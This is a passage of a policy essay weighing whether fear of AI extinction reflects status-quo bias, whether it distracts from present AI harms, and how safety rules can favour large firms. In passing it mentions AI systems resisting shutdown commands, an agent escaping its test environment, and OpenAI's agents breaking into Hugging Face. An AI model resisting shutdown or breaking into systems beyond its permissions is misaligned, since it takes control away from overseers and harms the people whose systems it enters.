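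Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he denies that reasoning has driven much of the change in values. If competition and accident drove it, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing our reasons, and we might be just as horrified by our successors. In that case, it is unclear why we should copy the Greeks' restraint.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about one generation deciding what later ones will value, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem. But this unease is about controlling the future. It has less force against measures that only keep AIs from killing people, since someone can support those without trying to dictate what later generations value.

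### Worriers who like technology

One reader replied to Hanson that he and many others who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, generally welcome new technologies. The history of the field supports him. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which someone who feared change would be unlikely to do.

This is a good answer to the claim that people who worry about AI fear all technology, but a weaker one to the charge of othering. Someone can love foreign food and travel and still not want a foreign boss. Gene therapy and nuclear reactors change what people can do, but they don't create new beings who might compete with people for power. Even a drug that doubled human intelligence would leave people like those alive today in control of the future.

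A better comparison would be with other powerful newcomers, such as aliens, genetically enhanced soldiers who answered to nobody, and large numbers of copied human brains. If the people worried about AI would be equally wary of all these, their worry is about power that nobody can check. Hanson has a case if they would trust copied brains with the same powers and the same record of behavior as AI. The reader who answered him compared advanced AI to an invasion by superintelligent aliens, but that fits either explanation because aliens are both powerful and strange.

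The reply also covers only the professionals, and members of the public who worry about AI may have quite different attitudes. The most concerned Americans in Rafe and colleagues' data also disapproved more strongly of dangerous driving, but a dislike of novelty doesn't explain that, since cars are over a century old.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs merely because it is current. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% preferred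 the more reliable one. People probably preferred what they were used to, though it is possible that the two groups had opposite tastes.

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for people who say that safely raising human intelligence would make the world worse. Almost none of these people want to lower it either, so they must think that today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since few of the many possible levels would be better than those on either side. Under the test, they have to explain why today's level is one of the few.

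People who oppose a change can sometimes justify keeping things as they are. Americans might reasonably keep feet and pounds, even if metric units are better, because switching would be expensive. Evolution may have tuned some quantities, such as the size of the heart, close to their best values. A change may also risk a large loss for a small gain. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to justify the status quo, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

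We can apply the test to the speed of AI progress by asking people who think faster progress would be bad whether slower progress than today's would be bad too. Most people who call for restraint would say no, because they want slower progress. They don't think today's pace is ideal, so the test shows no bias toward it. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should leave more to chance. They say his view may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence than they have now.

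Anyone who opposes both slowing AI down and speeding it up has to explain why the current pace is best. That group may include the AI researchers who chose the current pace in AI Impacts' latest survey. They may have good reasons, such as that companies and schools have already planned around it. But under this test for fear of change, they have to justify their view before people who worry about AI do.

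Worried people pass this version of the test too easily, because someone who simply hated change would also want AI to progress more slowly. A harder version is whether it would be bad for AI to be more capable than it is now, and also bad for it to be less capable. Someone who wants to keep today's chatbots and forbid anything better has to explain why the right level happens to be the one that companies have reached. This is especially hard for someone who wanted to stop for good at GPT-4 in 2023 and now wants to stop for good at today's much stronger models. Her ideal has moved with the status quo, as it would if she were biased toward it. The objection doesn't apply to the open letter of March 2023, which called only for a temporary pause.

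The usual defense is the argument from risk, which holds that the best level of capability is whatever people can reliably control, and that this level rises as methods of control improve. Suppose that a step beyond that level has a 95% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 5% chance of a loss worth 1,000. Its expected value is 9.5 minus 50, or −40.5, so refusing it involves no bias. If the chance of the loss is instead one in a thousand, the expected value is about 9, and refusing looks timid. The result of the test therefore depends on how likely disaster is, which people already disagree about. Bostrom and Ord add that an intervention's benefits can include protection from other dangers. AI that helped to stop pandemics would have such a benefit.

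They also note that the test is less decisive for very large changes. It would be odd if today's doorway height were exactly the best one, but not if the best height were somewhere between today's and 50 feet. Going from present AI to a system that surpasses people at everything would be a very large change.

### Running the test twice

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is for people who think a change in either direction would be bad. In their story, a chemical in the water supply would cause mild brain damage, so people take a permanent gene therapy to offset it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will make everyone smarter. Hardly anybody would poison the water to prevent this. Taking the therapy with no chemical in the water would have had the same outcome, so people who welcome that outcome have a reason to favor enhancement even without the chemical.

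The same story can be told about the pace of AI in either direction. In one version, an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the rate of progress, and governments use subsidies to restore it. In the other, a discovery doubles the rate, and governments impose limits that bring it back to its original level.

| Stage | After the earthquake | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | Half today's pace | Twice today's pace |
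| Governments respond | Today's pace | Today's pace |
| The shock passes but the policy stays | Twice today's pace | Half today's pace |

Someone who would pay the subsidies and keep them after the factories reopened has a reason to want faster progress now, while someone who would impose the limits and keep them after the discovery had run its course has a reason to want slower progress. Many worried people would impose and keep the limits but would not pay the subsidies at all, which is consistent and shows no attachment to the present pace.

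A person who would adopt each policy and then drop it, each time to return to today's pace, may be biased. Even that preference can be sensible. Bostrom and Ord give the example of average height, which might be worth keeping from rising or falling because buildings and clothes suit people's current height.

None of this can show that people who worry about AI are right, because the test detects only one kind of error. Enthusiasts may have the opposite bias and like new things because they are new, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in the case of enhancement. Someone who thinks every past acceleration was good and every future one will be has passed no harder a test than someone who thinks the opposite.

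### Recurring panics about technology

Psychologists have found that novelty affects what people think of a technology. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 adults from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one, the researchers told people about an unfamiliar technology and varied only when it had supposedly appeared. People judged it more favorably if they believed it had appeared before they were born. In the other three, a person's age when a real technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude toward it.

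The experiment is good evidence that age alone can sway judgment. It doesn't show that people misjudge newer technologies, because they may instead be too comfortable with the ones they grew up with. People born in 1950, for example, grew up with cigarettes and leaded gasoline, which are both harmful.

Protzko and Schooler found in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Young adults use AI most, but their worry about it has been rising, which counts against familiarity as the whole explanation of attitudes to AI. The rise counts less against Smiley and Fisher's findings. Even the youngest adults can remember life before ChatGPT, so those findings would lead us to expect contentment with AI mainly among today's small children.

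The psychologist Amy Orben traces such fears over decades in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, after studying hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. Similar warnings followed about comic books, television, video games and social media. Novels had caused alarm in the 18th century, and Greek philosophers had complained about writing.

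Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People notice that a new technology is taking up young people's time and link it to an existing problem, such as juvenile crime. Politicians gain attention by sharing the concern, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. At first they ask crude questions, such as whether television makes children violent, without distinguishing between kinds of television or kinds of children. Before they have useful answers, another technology arrives and everyone moves on.

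So these panics usually end without anyone settling whether the fear was justified. Parents stopped worrying about radio when they started worrying about television instead. The fact that a fear was forgotten therefore doesn't show that it was wrong, though few people would now defend Preston's view of crime dramas.

Orben's paper is often useful to people who want to dismiss a fear. *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, introduces the subject with "generations of fear mongers" who blamed new inventions for society's ills. Orben herself mainly criticizes research for being slow and repetitive. She thinks strict precaution could block valuable technologies, but she also warns that waiting for full evidence can leave a technology too entrenched to control. She thinks it is "just a matter of time"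 before someone invents a seriously harmful one. She wants scientists to advise earlier and governments to keep revising their decisions.

Some worry about AI fits Orben's pattern closely, especially worry about what chatbots do to schoolchildren, but worry about extinction fits it less well. Orben notes that moral panics usually concern a technology's effect on a group with little power, such as children, and that the critics seem to consider themselves immune. People who fear extinction expect to die along with everyone else. Many of them also build or study AI systems, whereas radio engineers did not lead the campaign against radio.

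### What a record of false alarms can prove

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new technologies do serious harm, and that the public panics about 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. It will panic about 90 technologies, of which 9 are harmful. A technology that people panic about then has a 10% chance of being harmful, the same as any other new technology, so the panic is a reason for neither fear nor calm. A history of false alarms would be reassuring only if people panicked more readily about harmless technologies than about harmful ones.

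A fair history is also hard to assemble. Fears of novels and radio make good stories, and people who want to mock a new fear seek them out. Someone who wanted to defend a new fear could begin with leaded gasoline. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that it would slowly poison the public, but companies sold it for most of the century. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, because the disaster doesn't happen if people act in time. And nobody would survive to record a warning of human extinction that came true, so no survey of the past could include one.

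The European Environment Agency's first study of early warnings, in 2001, contained only cases in which people had ignored a real danger. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For a second volume, in 2013, the agency examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones, according to PreventionWeb. Irish Environment lists them as food irradiation, saccharin, a corn disease, and the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. In about 30 of the 88 cases, the evidence showed a real risk.

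The low count of four false alarms in 88 cases depends on how the agency defined a false alarm. A critic at Cambridge Network objected that the agency counted one only if regulators had acted on it and scientists were highly confident that the risk was low. That definition leaves out scares that never led to regulation, which would include many of Orben's, and possible dangers about which scientists are still unsure. Unnecessary caution is also hard to detect. If a company drops a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. More than half of the agency's cases were neither clear false alarms nor clear dangers, so the study is better evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable than that alarms are usually right.

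Hanson has a more practical concern about false alarms. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that if many people raised the alarm about AI too early, the public would learn to treat such warnings as fearmongering and ignore them when the problem became acute. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. His concern makes sense even if that estimate is wrong, and it gives people who believe in the danger a reason not to overstate it.

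### Telling fear of change from a judgment of danger

An experiment could separate fear of change from a judgment of danger more directly than history can. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar AI system to four random groups, varying whether it was new or had been in use for 40 years, and whether it had reliably obeyed shutdown commands or resisted them. The system's age should affect worry most if worry is fear of change, while its response to the commands should matter most if worry is a judgment of danger. People might reasonably assume that somebody would have noticed any serious fault in a 40-year-old system, so all the descriptions would need to state the same length of testing.

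The researchers could test for othering by describing the same behavior each time and varying whether an AI, a copied human brain or a genetically enhanced person was responsible. Greater fear of the AI would support Hanson, unless people had good reason to expect the others to behave better in situations the description left out.

Fear of novelty should fade as people get used to AI, while a judgment of danger should depend on what the systems do. Pew found that Americans were as concerned about AI in daily life in 2026 as in 2023, though far more of them had used it by 2026. That is some evidence against the theory that they only needed time to adjust, but it doesn't show that they were judging the danger of catastrophe.

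One way to tell whether a person's worry about AI is fear of change is to ask what would change her mind. The 2025 statement against superintelligence, for example, set conditions for lifting the ban it called for. A person who objected to change as such would have no reason to offer conditions. Hanson would reply that the conditions can be impossible to meet, as he has said of the demand that AIs always do exactly what we would have wanted. So people who worry about AI ought to name tests that a real system could pass, such as going years without attempting to evade its operators.

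People who are not worried should be able to answer the same question. Hanson said in 2019 that he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act. Anyone who thinks the break-in at Hugging Face was not such a sign should be able to describe one that would be.

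## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Warnings about extinction could do harm even if everyone who gave them were sincere and free of prejudice. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited, so if a possible catastrophe takes up more of them, less may remain for people whom AI harms today, such as a defendant whom court software wrongly marks as likely to reoffend. Many of these people are poor or belong to minorities, so the objection is that other people's fear of the future leaves the disadvantaged with less help.

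*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the same charge on behalf of poor countries. It accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites the misinformation wars Kenya went through before today's chatbots existed.

### Three versions of the charge

Lazar and colleagues answered the extinction statement in May 2023, arguing mainly about urgency. They thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off, and concluded that present harms should come first. They wanted people to talk more about what to do instead of alarming the public with vague projections. They thought extreme future risks should stay in the conversation but not dominate it. They also asked why anyone would trust us to handle future AI if we won't do the hard work of handling today's.

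The argument that present harms are more urgent than extinction is weaker now than it was in 2023, because some company researchers now put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. A distant danger can also be urgent if the defense takes a long time to build, as a sea wall does.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains in more detail how talk of extinction could draw attention from other problems. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they concentrate on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues expect concern about extinction to crowd out work on privacy, biased decisions and lost jobs, as well as climate change and pandemics. One of the paper's four authors is a vice president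 at Google, which has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

They also claim that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". Limited resources alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. Their reason must be that work on present problems also makes extinction less likely, while much of the work on preventing extinction doesn't help people being harmed now.

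In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that calculating expected benefits in lives saved draws attention from present harms. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, its expected benefit is 8,000 lives. Counting 100 trillion future people as well raises that to 100 million, which no measure against biased lending can match. The calculation leaves out rights and dignity because nobody can convert them into lives saved. Loi and colleagues conclude that people who reason this way can't treat present harms as comparably important.

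They say the method then spreads through money and staff. They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023, and a fellowship it ran that placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They argue that this harms democratic governance, the environment and corporate accountability.

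The objection is a good one against anyone who decides by this arithmetic alone, but Open Philanthropy evidently didn't, since most of its grants went to other causes. A donor who fully trusted the larger figure would have stopped buying malaria nets. Katz's placement shows that Open Philanthropy had access to Senator Heinrich's office, but not that Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

If worry about extinction crowds out attention to present harms, then as that worry grows, the public should care less about present harms than it otherwise would, and journalists, funders and legislators should do less about them. Concern and action could both still increase, but by less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

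### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best test of the effect on the public is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, and registered their hypotheses before each one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

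The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

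The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
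| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows would show negative numbers. There is only one, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise instead. If anything, reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. Participants in every group of the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

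These results are good evidence that readers don't stop caring about biased software after seeing a few headlines about extinction. They are weaker evidence about competition for limited attention, because participants could give every danger the top rating, while a senator has to choose which bills get a hearing. The first two experiments did ask participants to rank the risks and say whether they would sign a petition, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and by 2024 the participants who saw no headlines had probably already read plenty about extinction. The experiments didn't test editors, grant officers or legislators, whose choices matter most to Richards and colleagues.

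### News coverage and searches

Little of the news about AI's dangers is about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% covered legal risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, and 7.2% covered existential risks. African outlets gave existential risks the least coverage of any region and societal risks the most, so the press there had not adopted the priorities of wealthy northern countries.

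Environmental harm got less coverage than extinction, at 1.9% of articles. It is the one present harm in the study that talk of extinction could plausibly have crowded out, though journalists might have ignored it anyway. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the articles, and when Allaham and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that it had put about 15% of the items in a plainly wrong category.

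If talk of extinction crowded out present harms, the effect would appear as a change in coverage over time. In Sweden, the number of articles about AI jumped after the release of ChatGPT, and *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that those about short-term risks increased most, while those about long-term risks rose modestly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. It also found that more articles mentioned "AI risks" without saying which, so readers could come away worried without learning about either present harms or extinction.

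Search interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023, although interest in autonomous weapons fell. These findings come from an analysis of Google searches from January 2022 to late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on in a philosophical review that addresses whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The analyst worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

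The author also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that no hidden cause moved both kinds of interest at once, which the author conceded was unrealistic. ChatGPT probably made people more curious about AI in general, and that rise could hide a modest shift of attention away from present harms.

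### Where the money would have gone

Funding is far more lopsided than news coverage. The Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League were tiny next to Open Philanthropy's $336 million, but they were growing. Ford gave the group $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. It also raised its support for Gebru's research institute that month. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

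So the money grew in the year critics feared it would shrink. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, and these figures end in 2023, so they can't rule out a slower shift.

The funding gap between the two fields doesn't show that one took money from the other. Given what else Open Philanthropy funded, a dollar not spent on AI safety would more likely have gone to malaria nets than to an audit of hiring software. At the common rough estimate of $5,000 per life saved, spending $336 million on nets would have saved about 67,000 people, nearly all of them poor. That is a greater loss to disadvantaged people than the one critics usually name.

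Whether the safety grants were a good use of the money depends on what they achieved. To do as much good as the nets for people alive today, they would have had to cut the chance of extinction by about one in 120,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, which supports the complaint by Loi and colleagues that such calculations seem more precise than they are. For the same reason, critics can't show that the money was wasted.

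Work on extinction risk and work on present harms are more likely to compete inside an organization with a fixed budget. In August 2025, Loi and colleagues reviewed job listings at OpenAI and Anthropic and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. The review was informal and covered a single month, but a company that hires 20 safety researchers has to decide what they study.

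### What legislators have done

American states have passed more AI laws as worry about extinction has spread. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. So the number of AI laws a legislature can pass isn't fixed. But the share of bills that became law fell from about 16% to 12%, which may mean that bills now compete more for legislators' time.

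Most of the activity in state legislatures concerns present harms. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that 34 states have considered close to 100 bills on chatbots, far more than on any other AI subject. Fourteen states passed laws in 2026 on companion chatbots (those that act as a friend or partner) or something similar. Republicans controlled eight of those states and Democrats six, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that legislators also paid more attention to frontier models, so interest in the two subjects grew together.

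The committees that advise state legislatures have hardly discussed loss of control. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports these committees had published. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports, and worsening inequality or declining job quality in 44%. None discussed AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with ours. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in at most 16%.

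The committees covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks across the economy, and in farming they mentioned no risks. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry. In these reports, hope of economic growth seems to draw much more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction does.

British politics offers more evidence than American politics that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. When the British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger. A House of Lords committee later warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The organizers had said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation, but this helps a person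 wrongly refused a loan only if those processes produce results.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began dismantling his AI policies, calling them barriers to innovation, and proposed a ten-year halt to state regulation, which Congress rejected. The administration did not cite extinction among its reasons, and the halt would have blocked state rules against catastrophe as well as those against present harms.

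### The premises of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues try to state the distraction argument precisely. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he has a professional interest in the argument failing. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.
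2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

They ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would lead anyone to neglect present harms. Investment did rise, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and oil executives have dominated debates too, usually by playing down danger. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

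The argument is weakest on causation, because even where an effect exists, critics have rarely shown that talk of extinction produced it. The second premise also holds only if the amount of attention is fixed, but concern about one danger of a technology can lead people to ask about its others. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to keep a system under control.

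Some of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they cite Google's decision to switch off an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. One company's response to one embarrassment is weak evidence of how companies usually steer debate. Their four effects also leave out limited research money and public attention, which are central to Richards and colleagues' argument. Swoboda and colleagues show that critics haven't proved their case, but not that no distraction occurs.

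Calling something a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than whatever it displaces. A surgeon who leaves a broken finger to treat a stopped heart isn't distracted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends the assumption openly, arguing that after 60 years of predictions none of the expected warning signs had appeared, while job losses and bias were plain to see. Its evidence stops in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the chance of catastrophe is near 10%, moving some attention to it is sensible even if other causes get less, but almost any attention is too much if the chance is one in a billion. Counting articles and grants can't show which view is right.

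### Remedies that serve both concerns

A common reply is that extinction risks and present harms often call for the same measures. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that some present harms may make a catastrophe more likely. For instance, misinformation that leads people to distrust health officials would make an engineered pandemic harder to stop. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated which harms would be most severe over the next five years, and their top five included false information and concentrated power as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities.

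The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both concerns. It sets rules for systems that screen job applicants or judge who gets credit, and it requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. Developers of both kinds of system must report serious incidents, which include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. An office that learns to investigate a biased hiring system also gains staff and procedures for investigating an agent that escapes its test environment. However, the rules on hiring and credit have yet to take effect, so the overlap has so far done little for people facing those systems.

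Audits for present harms and audits for extinction risk overlap less than they seem to. Engine describes an Illinois bill that requires outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. Any auditor needs access to the model and the company's records, but a test for bias compares how the model treats different groups of people, while a test for loss of control might check whether it resists being switched off. An auditor who has a month for the work has to divide that time between the two tests.

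Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. A rejected job applicant can sue, and the threat of many such suits gives a company reason to check its software. No one could sue after an extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible long before it had paid for the damage. Liability can still help prevent a catastrophe if it makes companies fix the smaller failures that come before one.

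The two concerns conflict over open release, in which a developer lets anyone download a model and run it. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on open release make sense if the aim is to prevent an AI system from escaping human control, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But the same limits can make AI less transparent and help monopolies. A university team testing whether a model treats black patients worse can examine a downloaded copy freely, but if the model is closed, the team depends on the access the company allows.

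A rule could restrict only models that fail tests for dangerous abilities and leave the others open to researchers. But the most capable models would be the most likely to fail, and if companies use them for the most important decisions, those are also the models outsiders most need to examine for bias.

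## How safety rules can protect large firms

Several safety measures, including limits on open release, could help the largest AI companies. Such measures can favor incumbents, meaning firms or groups that already hold a strong position and could lose it to newcomers. Economists worked out how this happens by studying industries such as trucking and aluminum, long before anyone proposed rules for AI.

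### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which officials then design and operate "primarily for its benefit". Many economists once assumed instead that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians can supply because only the state can force people to obey, and that industries get in exchange for campaign money, votes and jobs. Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018) reprints the paper's opening, in which Stigler grants that a government may also force regulation on an industry.

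Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that firms prefer rules that keep newcomers out to subsidies, which they usually have to share with newcomers. Even a clause that exempts existing firms from a new requirement is enough, since only later arrivals then have to meet it.

The public often fails to stop rules that protect large firms because each person loses so little. If a rule gives ten firms $10 million each and costs 100 million households a dollar each, the firms have good reason to hire lobbyists, but households have little reason to read the bill.

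Stigler's evidence was thin. In the 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railroad hauls were short, and trucks competed most with trains on those routes. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with short hauls may have been more crowded, so heavy trucks endangered more people there. Within about a decade of his paper, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and passed environmental laws that industry fought. Stigler's paper gives a good reason to expect industries to seek regulation, but it doesn't show that they usually get what they want.

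A rule can also protect both the public and large firms. Conversable Economist (2022) describes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, who gives the example of drug approval. Safety tests are expensive, and an established company can afford them more easily than a small one. Patients may still be better off with the tests.

### Raising a rival's costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a rival out of business. The rival may doubt that the firm will keep its prices that low. Raising a rival's costs forces it to charge more or produce less straight away, which lets the first firm raise its own prices. Salop and Scheffman (1987) showed that raising rivals' costs can work even if the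 rivals stay in business.

*Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of the aluminum company Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors. Smelting aluminum takes a lot of electricity, so competitors without those suppliers had to pay more. Regulation can also raise competitors' costs, without a secret contract, because the government makes everyone comply.

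Economists first applied the theory mainly to costs that rise with output, such as wages. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extended it to fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. Safety rules often impose fixed costs. For example, writing a risk assessment for a model takes about as much work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

### Baptists and bootleggers

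In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations. He expected businesses to welcome his help in getting rid of expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains why. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they profit from selling illegal liquor while the bars are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Yandle's theory explains why such laws last, but it doesn't address whether the Baptists are right about drinking.

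In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using Prohibition as his example. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition from start-ups and free, open software. He says people whose salaries or grants depend on warning about AI are probably bootleggers too. He expects the bootleggers to win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. He concedes that exposing motives isn't enough, and separately argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive.

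Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to make banks safer. The largest banks then grew much larger. Peltzman agrees that the costs of the law drove out many smaller banks, which partly supports Andreessen's argument. But some of the growth came earlier and for other reasons, as when JPMorgan Chase took over two failing rivals, Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, in 2008. The size of the banks also doesn't show whether the law made another crisis less likely.

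The comparison with bootleggers is inexact too. A bootlegger profits by ignoring a law that his competitors obey, but a large AI company would have to obey the new rules itself, more like a bar owner who holds one of the town's few liquor licenses. The company would gain only if the rules cost its competitors more than they cost it, which depends on how legislators write them.

Opponents of regulation form coalitions of the same kind. Many programmers sincerely believe that software should be free for anyone to use and change, and investors in AI start-ups, such as Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, stand to make money if the programmers get their way. Techdirt lists the firm among OpenAI's investors, so it might also profit from rules that kept OpenAI's competitors out.

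### A worked example

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year, whatever its size. The figures are illustrative, and the real costs of the new state laws are still unknown. The last column shows what happens if legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
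|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Without the exemption, the rule costs the smallest company about 1,300 times as much, relative to its size, as it costs the largest. It could wipe out the small company's profits while barely affecting the giant's. With the exemption, the small company has the advantage because it pays nothing. The company just above the exemption threshold now suffers most, because it competes with smaller companies that pay nothing and a giant that pays almost nothing relative to its size.

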